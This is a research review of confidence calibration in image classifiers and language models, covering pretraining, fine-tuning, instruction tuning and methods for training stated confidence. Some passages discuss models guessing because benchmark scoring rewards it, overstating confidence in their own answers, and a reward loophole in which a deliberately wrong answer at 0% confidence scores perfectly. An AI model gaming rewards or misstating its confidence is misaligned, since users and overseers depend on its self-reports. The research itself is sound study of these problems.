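It is hard to tell how much of a language model's success on a new topic comes from features that carry over from other topics, because its training data may well have included the new one. Image researchers have more control because they can pretrain a network on a general collection of images, fine-tune it on a specific task, and compare it with a network trained only on that task.

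In 2018, researchers argued that pretraining on ImageNet mostly saves time, since networks trained from scratch for long enough become just as accurate. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, replied that much of the benefit doesn't show up in accuracy. They pretrained networks on a low-resolution version of ImageNet and fine-tuned them on three smaller image sets. They then measured calibration error, which is the root mean square of the gap between confidence and accuracy, and how well low confidence identifies out-of-distribution images such as noise, textures and scenery. The table gives both measures in percent, first for networks trained from scratch and then for pretrained networks.

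| Image set | Calibration error | AUROC for detecting OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4 / 2.9 | 91.5 / 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.3 / 3.6 | 69.4 / 83.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8.5 / 4.2 | 71.8 / 73.9 |

Pretraining at least halved the calibration error on all three datasets. The researchers had removed Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes from the pretraining data, so the gain on that dataset can't come from having seen them. Pretraining on photographs of places lowered the error on CIFAR-10 to 3.1%, almost as much of an improvement as pretraining on ImageNet gave. Both results suggest that general visual features improve calibration.

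The calibration tests all used images from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, so they don't show whether confidence stays reliable in a new domain. The pretrained networks also trained for only 10 or 20 passes over the target images, while the others trained for 100, so some of the improvement could come from having less time to overfit.

### Effective robustness and the role of variety

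Later studies tested changed inputs, but they measured correctness rather than confidence. Their usual measure is *effective robustness*. When researchers plot models' accuracy on the original test set against their accuracy on a shifted one, models trained from scratch often fall close to a line (after a rescaling of the axes). Effective robustness is how far a model lies above that line:

$$\text{ER}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \ell\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\bigr)$$

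Here $\ell$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. If models with 80% accuracy on the original test usually get 60% on the shifted one, a model that gets 80% on the original and 67% on the shifted test has an effective robustness of 7 points. Subtracting $\ell$ matters because a model can do better on shifted data just by being more accurate overall.

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, used this measure to study what makes pretraining data useful. Their models had to identify 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, a task called iWildCam, and the shifted test used cameras in new places. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of animals found, and averaged it over species so that rare ones count as much as common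 ones.

The amount of pretraining data mattered most. Pretraining on 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number used for fine-tuning, already gave a clear gain over training from scratch, while 5,000 gave practically none. The variety of the images mattered surprisingly little. Pretraining on inanimate objects gave about the same effective robustness as pretraining on animals. For a fixed number of images, the number of classes made no difference, and neither did whether each class included 4 or 12 kinds of thing.

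Breadth may still help, since even the narrower collections contained a wide range of natural photographs. When the researchers pretrained on computer-generated fractals, the benefit was much smaller than with the same number of photographs. Realistic images from the generator Stable Diffusion worked as well as photographs at 150,000 images but slightly less well at a million. Pretraining data should apparently share the general character of the target images but need not show the same subjects. The result may also depend on the task, since the researchers note that pretraining brings no such gain on fMoW, a set of satellite images.

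### Failures of extrapolation and biases in the data

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) offers an explanation for such differences between tasks. A model may fail because it has to extrapolate to inputs unlike any in its fine-tuning data, such as night photographs when it was fine-tuned only on daylight ones. It may also fail on familiar kinds of input because the fine-tuning data contained a misleading pattern. The paper's rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with extrapolation but not with biases in the fine-tuning data.

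They derive the rule from logistic regression. Suppose that the fine-tuning inputs vary only in some directions, for example in shape but never in lighting. Training by gradient descent from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ then ends at

$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + P_{\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The fine-tuning data fully determine the first term. The second term is the part of the initial weights along directions in which those data never vary. Pretraining changes the initial weights, so it can affect how the model handles lighting but not what it has learned about shape.

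Experiments with deep networks mostly agreed. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks on four altered versions of ImageNet. Effective robustness was substantial when the test images had an unfamiliar tint or were upside down. It was close to zero when a tint linked to particular classes in training was no longer linked to them, and when only the class frequencies changed. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set that closely resembles ImageNet, none of 55 pretrained models gained more than 1.8 points, although one had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image–text pairs.

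Biases in the training data can also make confidence unreliable, as a variation on one of the paper's examples shows. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and 90% of the training photographs of cats are indoors while 90% of those of dogs are outdoors. A classifier that uses only the setting can label every outdoor photograph "dog" with 90% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. If the pattern reverses in new photographs, only 10% of these labels are right, but the confidence is still 90%. The new photographs aren't of an unfamiliar kind, because the training data included both animals in both settings.

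Better fine-tuning data can correct this. In a set of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women but 2% of the men are blond, so models learn to predict hair colour partly from gender. Cohen-Wang and colleagues edited portraits to change only the hair colour, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on 64 original and edited images, all of women. The resulting model did better on its worst group than the same pretrained model fine-tuned on the whole biased set, and pretraining helped it extend what it had learned to men. A few carefully balanced contract examples might likewise work better for a language model than a large collection with a misleading pattern, but the study tested only images.

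### Confidence under realistic image shifts

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how pretraining affects confidence in new conditions, reported in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including classifying chest X-rays, mammograms, tissue slides and wildlife photographs. They then tested the models on images from scanners, populations, places or staining procedures that differed from those in the training data. Some models started from random weights, and others from large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2.

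The pretrained models were consistently better calibrated on both the original and the shifted images. Their Brier scores were lower, partly because they were more accurate, but their ECE was lower too. A separate comparison of model sizes indicated that the gain came from pretraining rather than the number of parameters. These findings extend the 2019 result to shifted inputs and a wider range of tasks, and support broad pretraining as a starting point for a specialised classifier.

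Pretrained models still benefited from other measures. Correcting their output scores improved calibration on shifted images, though such corrections often made calibration worse on the original images. Averaging several fine-tuned pretrained models gave the best results overall. It is unclear how much of the gain from pretraining comes from transferable features and how much from familiarity, since a huge pretraining collection may already have included images like the shifted ones.

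### What breadth costs

Raising a domain's share of the training data can take several times as much text as the domain already has. Suppose contracts make up 10 billion of a trillion tokens, and a developer wants to raise their share from 1% to 5% without removing anything. The developer must add about 42 billion tokens of contract text, over four times the original amount. This increases the total data by only 4%, and the cost of a training run by roughly the same percentage, but a finished model needs further training before it benefits. Developers also can't give every domain a 5% share. With 1,000 domains, the average share is 0.1%, and adding text to one domain reduces the others' shares.

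New kinds of data are also harder to obtain than more of the same. Ramanujan and colleagues say that searching for new sources is often time-consuming, and suggest finding a few that work well and collecting as much data from them as possible. That advice suits a classifier for one task, but a general language model would get more text from domains it already covers well, and rare domains would make up a smaller share of its data.

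Someone also has to check what the data cover. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet images from those of a shifted set. They counted an image as covered if, according to the classifier, it could easily have come from ImageNet. A law firm could in principle do the same with its questions and a sample of the training text, but many developers of commercial models don't release their training data. The check can also be strict. It counted fewer than 50 images as covered in ObjectNet, another set of photographs often used to test ImageNet models. It also uses only inputs, so it would miss a misleading pattern like the one in the photographs of cats and dogs.

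### Where breadth fails

If a domain is missing from the training data, its share in the arithmetic above is zero, so errors in it add nothing to the training loss. The model's confidence there depends on what carries over from other domains. This may be enough for photographs from a new scanner, but a body of law that the training data never mention would probably be harder, since the right answers depend on facts the model has had no chance to learn.

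Facts that change after the data were collected, as in the earlier question about the prime minister, are a related problem. Adding more old text only makes the model more certain of the outdated answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an earlier report that lists extrapolation across time among the failures pretraining is unlikely to fix. Their results for images are somewhat more hopeful. On fMoW, where models were trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 and tested on images from 2016 and 2017, pretraining brought some effective robustness, measured on the region where each model did worst. But the kind of building in a photograph usually stays the same over time, unlike the correct answer to the question about the prime minister.

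Broad training also doesn't give a model a dependable way to signal that an input is unlike its training data. A network computes a probability for any input, familiar or not. Low confidence is some indication that an input is unfamiliar, and pretraining made that indication more reliable in the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues. But given a random CIFAR-100 image and a random image from outside that distribution, the pretrained network was still more confident about the outside image roughly one time in six.

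## Training on a domain's content: better answers, altered confidence

When broad training leaves a gap in contract law, a developer can train the model further on contract questions with known answers. This is called *supervised fine-tuning*, and it is a routine way to adapt a model to a new task. It usually improves the answers, but it also changes the model's confidence as a side effect, often leaving it too high for the model's new accuracy.

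### What fine-tuning optimises

Each training example pairs a question $x$ with a reference answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Fine-tuning minimises the log loss on the reference answer:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Pretraining and fine-tuning use the same loss, which favours calibration as long as a low training loss carries over to new data. This is less likely in fine-tuning, because domain datasets are small, often a few hundred to a few thousand examples, and training usually passes over them several times. From the second pass on, the model has already seen the answers and can lower its loss by memorising them. The loss on an example reaches zero only when the model gives the reference answer a probability of 1, so every pass pushes that probability up, even if nothing else the model has learned supports the answer.

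Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest probability, so raising a correct top answer's probability from 65% to 95% leaves accuracy unchanged. It does cut the loss on that training example from 0.43 to 0.05 nats. This higher confidence can carry over to new questions. Suppose fine-tuning raises the model's accuracy on the law firm's new questions from 65% to 75%. If its confidence on them is 80%, it is 5 points overconfident and its average loss is 0.570 nats. If more passes over the training data raise its confidence to 95% without improving accuracy, it is 20 points overconfident and its average loss is 0.787 nats. A developer who tracks only accuracy and training loss would miss this, because accuracy stays the same while training loss falls.

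### Known material inflates confidence most

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that training a model on facts it already knew made it more overconfident than training it on new ones. They sorted the questions of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, by whether the model Llama 3 8B already answered them correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on six equal-sized mixtures of known and unknown questions. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, and even a mixture with one known question in five produced worse calibration than one with none.

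When the model was trained on known questions, accuracy on the test set levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. Average confidence ended above 85% for both right and wrong answers. When the model was trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. The AUROC after 600 steps was 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the model trained on known questions.

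Deleting the known questions does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on the ARC-Challenge test but got worse on OpenBookQA. They also cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning on new facts can make a model hallucinate, so the material best for calibration may cause other problems. Training that targets confidence directly can reduce the inflation, as their method does by adding a penalty on the known questions.

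### Does fine-tuning change how confidence ranks answers?

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines whether confidence still identifies the better outputs after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned six models, from the small BART Base to Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, on English–Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension (SQuAD) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). For each model and dataset, they computed 12 confidence scores from token probabilities, agreement between repeated outputs, or both, giving 216 combinations of dataset, model and score.

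Translations are rarely just right or wrong, so the study uses a measure that accepts degrees of quality, the *prediction-rejection ratio* (PRR). The evaluator discards outputs one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve is then compared with the areas for random discarding and for an oracle that always discards the worst output:

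$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{conf}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers, ordered from least to most confident as wrong, right, wrong, right. The share of right answers starts at 0.50 and becomes 0.67, 0.50 and 1 as the least confident answer is removed each time, for an average of 0.67. The oracle averages 0.79 and random discarding 0.50, so the PRR is about 0.57. A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches random discarding, and a negative value is worse than random. PRR measures discrimination, although the study calls it calibration.

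PRR fell after fine-tuning in 112 of the 216 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and rose in 104 (47 significant). Before fine-tuning, however, the models often weren't attempting the task, so the researchers also compared the first pass over the data with the last. PRR fell in 110 combinations, but only two of the changes were significant. The largest drop from one pass to the next was 0.290, more than a quarter of the distance between random and perfect ranking.

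The even split between better and worse may partly be an artefact. Two of the 12 scores are average token probability, which is high when a model is sure, and average token entropy, which is high when it is unsure. Their changes are nearly equal and opposite for every model and dataset, such as +0.626 and −0.638 for BART on SQuAD. In a separate test on TruthfulQA, their AUROCs add up to about 1 for every model. Both patterns suggest the study ranked outputs by entropy without reversing its sign. If so, the same improvement would count as a gain for one score and a loss for the other. Token probability alone improved in 13 of the 18 model–dataset pairs and got worse in five, four of them on mathematics.

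The results for individual outputs fit the account of fine-tuning above. Average token probability rose from one pass to the next for most outputs, whether or not their quality improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, 51% of outputs became more confident but worse between the first pass and the last, while 12% became less confident but better. On SQuAD and GSM8K, confidence was also slightly higher for outputs that resembled the training data. An answer to a contract question might therefore get high confidence just because the question is worded like those in the firm's training set.

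### Instruction tuning

*Instruction tuning* is broader than domain fine-tuning. It turns a base model into an assistant that follows requests, often through supervised examples followed by reinforcement learning from human preferences. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. They ran the tuned versions both with a plain prompt and with the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's. The ECE in the table covers the probabilities of all four options, including the ones the model didn't choose.

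| Model | Accuracy (%), base / tuned with chat template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 / 69.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 / 79.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 / 73.0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 / 83.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 / 58.1 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 / 74.5 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

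On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. In each of the three families, the larger model's calibration worsened less. The comparison treats instruction tuning as a single step, so it doesn't show whether the supervised examples or the reinforcement learning worsened calibration more.

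### Higher confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model is more confident in an answer when it is presented as the model's own. They showed the tuned models a question and one of its four options as the answer, placing that answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. They then asked the models in three ways how confident they were.

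Confidence in the same answer was higher when it appeared as the model's own than when it appeared as the user's. The average difference was 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 points for a stated percentage and 27 points for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". For individual models, the difference ranged from 1.5 to 46 points. Confidence also rose for GPT-5.2, by 8, 11 and 22 points. A tendency to flatter users would have had the opposite effect. Since only one option can be right, the confidences in the four options should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged between about 200% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

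This suggests a simple remedy. An application can show the model's answer back to it as if the user had proposed it, then ask how likely it is to be right. Doing so lowered the average ECE on MMLU by 10 to 26 points, depending on how the researchers asked. Part of that gain comes from the test's design, because three quarters of the answers shown were wrong and almost anything that lowers confidence would help. But the remedy also reduced the average ECE on mathematics problems and open-ended questions. It needs no retraining, so a firm could easily test it on its own contract questions.

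### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why later training doesn't teach models to admit uncertainty. They argue that base models will state falsehoods even if their training text contains none, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Further training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, so OpenAI's summary of the work, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

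But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing beats abstaining unless $p$ is zero. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score this way. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, which gives them a reason to prefer models that guess.

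Their proposal is to state a required confidence $t$ in the prompt and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is

$$p - \frac{t}{1-t}\,(1-p)$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. With a required confidence of 75%, a wrong answer costs $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points and the expected score is $4p - 3$. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as 2, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.)

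The model from the first section, which had 80% confidence in all its answers, would answer every question under this rule. On 1,000 clinical questions it gets 950 right and 50 wrong and earns 800 points. On 1,000 contract questions it gets 650 right and 350 wrong and loses 400. If its confidence on contract questions matched its 65% accuracy, it would decline them all and score 0. Under ordinary grading, answering them would have earned it 650 points.

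The argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but not why their stated confidence is too high.

### How far later work supports the argument

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed version of the argument, adds some evidence from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still answered slightly more questions correctly. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini answered more questions correctly than o4-mini.

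They also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also became less accurate, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject the safeguard. The result supports the claim about incentives, but doesn't establish that benchmark scores caused the models to guess. Testing that would require training the same model under both scoring rules.

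Telling a model the penalty is apparently not enough to change its behaviour. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, and their average scores fell below zero, particularly on the difficult benchmarks HLE and GPQA. Also telling them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty made almost no difference. We would expect this from models that have learned to guess, but they may also never have learned to turn a penalty into a confidence cut-off for answering.

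Confidence does seem to affect whether a model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models the option to decline questions and concluded that their confidence drives the choice, after accounting for question difficulty. The two findings are compatible if a model has its own confidence cut-off for answering and doesn't adjust it to the stakes.

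Scores on the Omniscience Index, whose penalty corresponds to $t = 0.5$, have risen sharply, possibly because developers are responding to such penalties. The highest accuracy rose too, so less guessing can't fully explain the increase.

### What domain fine-tuning costs

The firm's first expense is labelled data. Wang and colleagues used between 580 and 16,000 training questions per task, plus more for validation and testing. If a lawyer needed five minutes to write and check each answer, labelling 4,452 questions, the size of OpenBookQA's training set, would take about 370 hours. The firm also needs fresh questions to measure confidence after training, because confidence on the training questions is inflated.

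The firm can keep its questions when it moves to a new base model, but it must repeat the training and the confidence checks, because an earlier calibration result may not hold even with the same data and settings. A stronger base model probably knows more of the answers already, and the experiments with known questions suggest that the same training set would inflate its confidence more.

Fine-tuning on one domain may also make a model's confidence less reliable in others. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, its ECE was 11.2 points on that test and between 13.5 and 23.4 points on six others, including business, history and psychology questions. Its accuracy ranged from 73% to 85% across the seven tests, but the sum of accuracy and ECE was always between 96% and 98%. If the model was overconfident throughout, that sum equals its average confidence, which was therefore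 almost the same on every test.

These figures show poor calibration outside the training domain, but not how much of it fine-tuning caused, because the comparison doesn't include the model's ECE before fine-tuning. The base and instruction-tuned pairs above compare models before and after training, but that training was broad rather than limited to a single domain. A firm that fine-tunes a model on contracts and also uses it for tax questions would have to measure its confidence on tax questions before and after fine-tuning to see what fine-tuning changed.

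## Training a model to state its confidence, and how far the skill transfers

The fine-tuning described so far trains a model on answers and changes its confidence as a side effect. A developer can also train the confidence directly, so that the model states 65% when its answer has a 65% chance of being right. This works well on questions similar to the training set. The gains are smaller on other subjects, where the model's stated confidence seems to depend on how consistently it gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

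### Learning from the agreement between repeated answers

A training example needs a target confidence, but a single answer is only right or wrong. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, obtained targets as follows:

1. They put each question to the model 10 times and kept its most common answer.
2. They counted the share $s$ of the 10 answers that matched it.
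3. They took all questions in the dataset with the same agreement $s$ and computed the share $a(s)$ on which the most common answer was right. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 8 matching answers out of 10 might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%.
4. They fine-tuned the model to reply with its most common answer and the confidence $\hat{c} = a(s) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise between −0.05 and 0.05.

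Adding noise to the targets did not measurably change calibration, but it made the model's stated confidence finer-grained. On trivia questions, the model used 81 different confidence values with the noise and 12 without it. Training uses the correct answers only through $a(s)$, so accuracy hardly changed. After training, the model needs only one response to give both an answer and a confidence.

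The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini. For the first three tests, the researchers trained it on other questions from the same dataset. For the last three, they trained it on all three datasets together.

| Test | ECE before / after | AUROC before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.61 / 0.05 | 0.52 / 0.68 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.53 / 0.76 |
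| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.41 / 0.08 | 0.75 / 0.83 |
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.71 / 0.75 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.63 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.67 / 0.73 |

The ECE of 0.75 on GSM8K is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They left out many questions on which all 10 answers agreed, to get a more even spread of agreement. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was right on 46% of the full dataset but only 23% of the test questions. Its average stated confidence before training must have been about 96%, so it was badly overconfident either way, but the error would be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions.

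Converting agreement to accuracy was essential for calibration. When Steyvers and colleagues trained the model on raw agreement, its ECE on GSM8K was 0.37, although its AUROC was about the same. On the same test questions, agreement among 10 samples had AUROCs of 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.79 on TriviaQA, close to those of the trained model. The training therefore seems to have taught the model to estimate its own agreement from a single response, while the labelled answers corrected the level of its stated confidence.

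That correction depends on the domain. When GPT-4.1-mini's agreement was used as its confidence, the ECE was 0.27 on the full GSM8K dataset and 0.08 on TriviaQA, so the same level of agreement can correspond to different accuracies. This might explain why calibration got worse on TruthfulQA. The model answered about 80% of those questions correctly but only 20% to 50% of the selected test questions from the training datasets, so it may have learned to state too little confidence on easier material. The other model in the study, Llama 3.1 70B, showed the same pattern more strongly. Its ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.09 on medicine and from 0.34 to 0.08 on law, but rose from 0.08 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA.

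### Rating one answer and comparing two

Steyvers and colleagues trained some models to rate their confidence on single questions and others to pick which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on one task didn't reliably improve the other, even though a model that can judge its chance of being right on one question should also be able to compare two. For GPT-4.1-mini, training on comparisons left the average ECE on medicine, law and misconceptions unchanged and lowered the AUROC by 0.02, a difference that could be due to chance. Training on single ratings didn't improve comparisons either.

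Training on both tasks together worked better. GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell to 0.15 on both medicine and law, and its AUROC rose to 0.79 on medicine and 0.66 on law. Llama's stated confidence also improved, but it was worse at comparing questions than a version trained only on comparisons. A developer who wants the model to choose which contract answers a lawyer should check first would have to test its comparisons separately from its stated percentages.

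### A reward for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and a program scores them, so its confidence can adjust as its answers improve. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as most benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this score. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $q$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

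$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. Its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the honest confidence, $p$, earns the most for any given answer. The reward is then $p^2$, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. In the contract example, where $p$ is 0.65, stating 80% earns 0.400 on average and stating 65% earns 0.4225.

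If a model were trained on the penalty alone, it could score perfectly by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence, whereas an honest answer at 65% confidence would incur an average penalty of 0.2275. The reward for correctness removes this loophole. Replacing the Brier score with log loss would bring it back, because an honest answer at 50% confidence would earn an average of $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake. Damani and colleagues therefore extend their proof only to scoring rules with a limited penalty.

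The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. With RLCR, the model answered 62.1% of the test questions correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 with the ordinary reward. On six other datasets, the average ECE was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.40 for the base model. RLCR helped in new domains, but its ECE there was seven times as large as on HotpotQA.

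During RLCR training, the model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence as a number. Removing this step at test time raised the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the other datasets. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

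Reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence values that the model produces. If the model states 95% after every answer, training cannot reward it for stating 65%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* proposes supervised fine-tuning beforehand to change the range of values the model uses. Damani and colleagues tried a similar warm-up for a model trained on mathematics. With the warm-up, the model's ECE on other subjects was 0.18 rather than 0.25, but its accuracy there was 43.8% rather than 50.9%.

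### From mathematics to factual questions

Two methods from 2026 improved on RLCR for models trained on mathematics and tested on factual questions. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has the model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the training target is the share of its attempts at that problem that succeed. After answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is right, and the target is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

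The researchers trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They ran RLCR in the same setup for comparison. The table gives ECE, then AUROC, for the confidence stated after answering. GPQA contains difficult science questions. The starting model had learned the response format but had no calibration training.

| Test and model size | Starting model | RLCR | CALIBER |
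|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 7B | 0.419 / 0.584 | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.093 / 0.585 |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 0.276 / 0.763 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.082 / 0.809 |
| SimpleQA, 7B | 0.720 / 0.592 | 0.546 / 0.655 | 0.296 / 0.669 |
| GPQA, 30B | 0.248 / 0.626 | 0.130 / 0.618 | 0.025 / 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, 30B | 0.298 / 0.597 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.111 / 0.857 |
| SimpleQA, 30B | 0.887 / 0.583 | 0.437 / 0.670 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

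CALIBER had the lower ECE in all six comparisons. To check whether the choice of targets mattered, Finlay and colleagues swapped them, so that the success rate became the target for the later confidence. This raised the ECE on all three factual tests at both model sizes, although on mathematics the 7B model did slightly better with the swapped targets. CALIBER was still badly calibrated on SimpleQA, where the models answered only about 5% of questions correctly and its ECE was 0.296 or more.

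*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small separate network to judge whether a model's answers are right. The method, CoCal, saves the model's activations while the model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning, and trains the network to predict from them which answers were correct. The network is a probe used as a monitor. The model itself isn't trained on confidence, so CoCal doesn't improve the confidence the model states.

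On mathematics, CoCal and RLCR were about equally well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.096 and 0.105 for Qwen3-8B. CoCal did better on five sets of factual questions, with an average ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.354 for RLCR, and an average AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.666. (CoCal's two factual scores come from versions with slightly different training targets.) CoCal's confidence still varied too little between question sets. Accuracy was 31.7% on one set and 57.1% on another, but the average confidence of the version with the lower ECE rose only from 35% to 44%.

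These results don't show which method transfers better, because the two studies used different models and different factual tests. Their findings on accuracy also differ. Ni and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics by 9.9 points, while Finlay and colleagues found a loss of less than one point. But in Finlay and colleagues' study, the 30B model got only 43% of the GPQA questions right after training with RLCR, compared with 60% after training with the ordinary reward. A developer would therefore have to measure both accuracy and calibration in each new domain.

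*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that probes trained in one domain gave inconsistent improvements when tested in another, across factual recall, logic and mathematics. The improvements depended on the model and the amount of training data. The confidence signals did carry over between datasets that required similar reasoning.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency farther away

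Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. They used 10 open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, medicine and arithmetic. MMLU-Pro and arithmetic each had a 4-option and a 10-option version, making five datasets. The models chose an option without step-by-step reasoning.

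To test transfer, the researchers put each topic entirely in either the training set or the test set. In medicine, for example, the models trained on topics including anatomy, surgery and pharmacology, and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases. The researchers chose the topics so that the models were about equally accurate on both sets, which makes harder questions an unlikely explanation for any drop in performance on the test set.

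For each question, they computed two quantities from the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ that the original model gave the $M$ options:

$$\text{Accuracy} = p_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \text{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

Accuracy here is the chance that the model picks the right option. Consistency is 0 when the model is equally likely to pick any option and 1 when it always picks the same one, even if that option is wrong.

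The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of each model, together with a probe on its last layer, to predict this accuracy from the question and its options. They trained every model five times on each dataset. On the held-out topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from an average of 0.04 to 0.73, and it rose for every model and dataset. Some of this rise may come from a change of method, because the models stated their confidence in words before training, but the probe supplied it afterwards.

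Despite the correlation of 0.73, the model's confidence often followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on the held-out medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was about right on questions the model usually answered correctly, but far too high on many that it almost always got wrong. Confidence also never fell below 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

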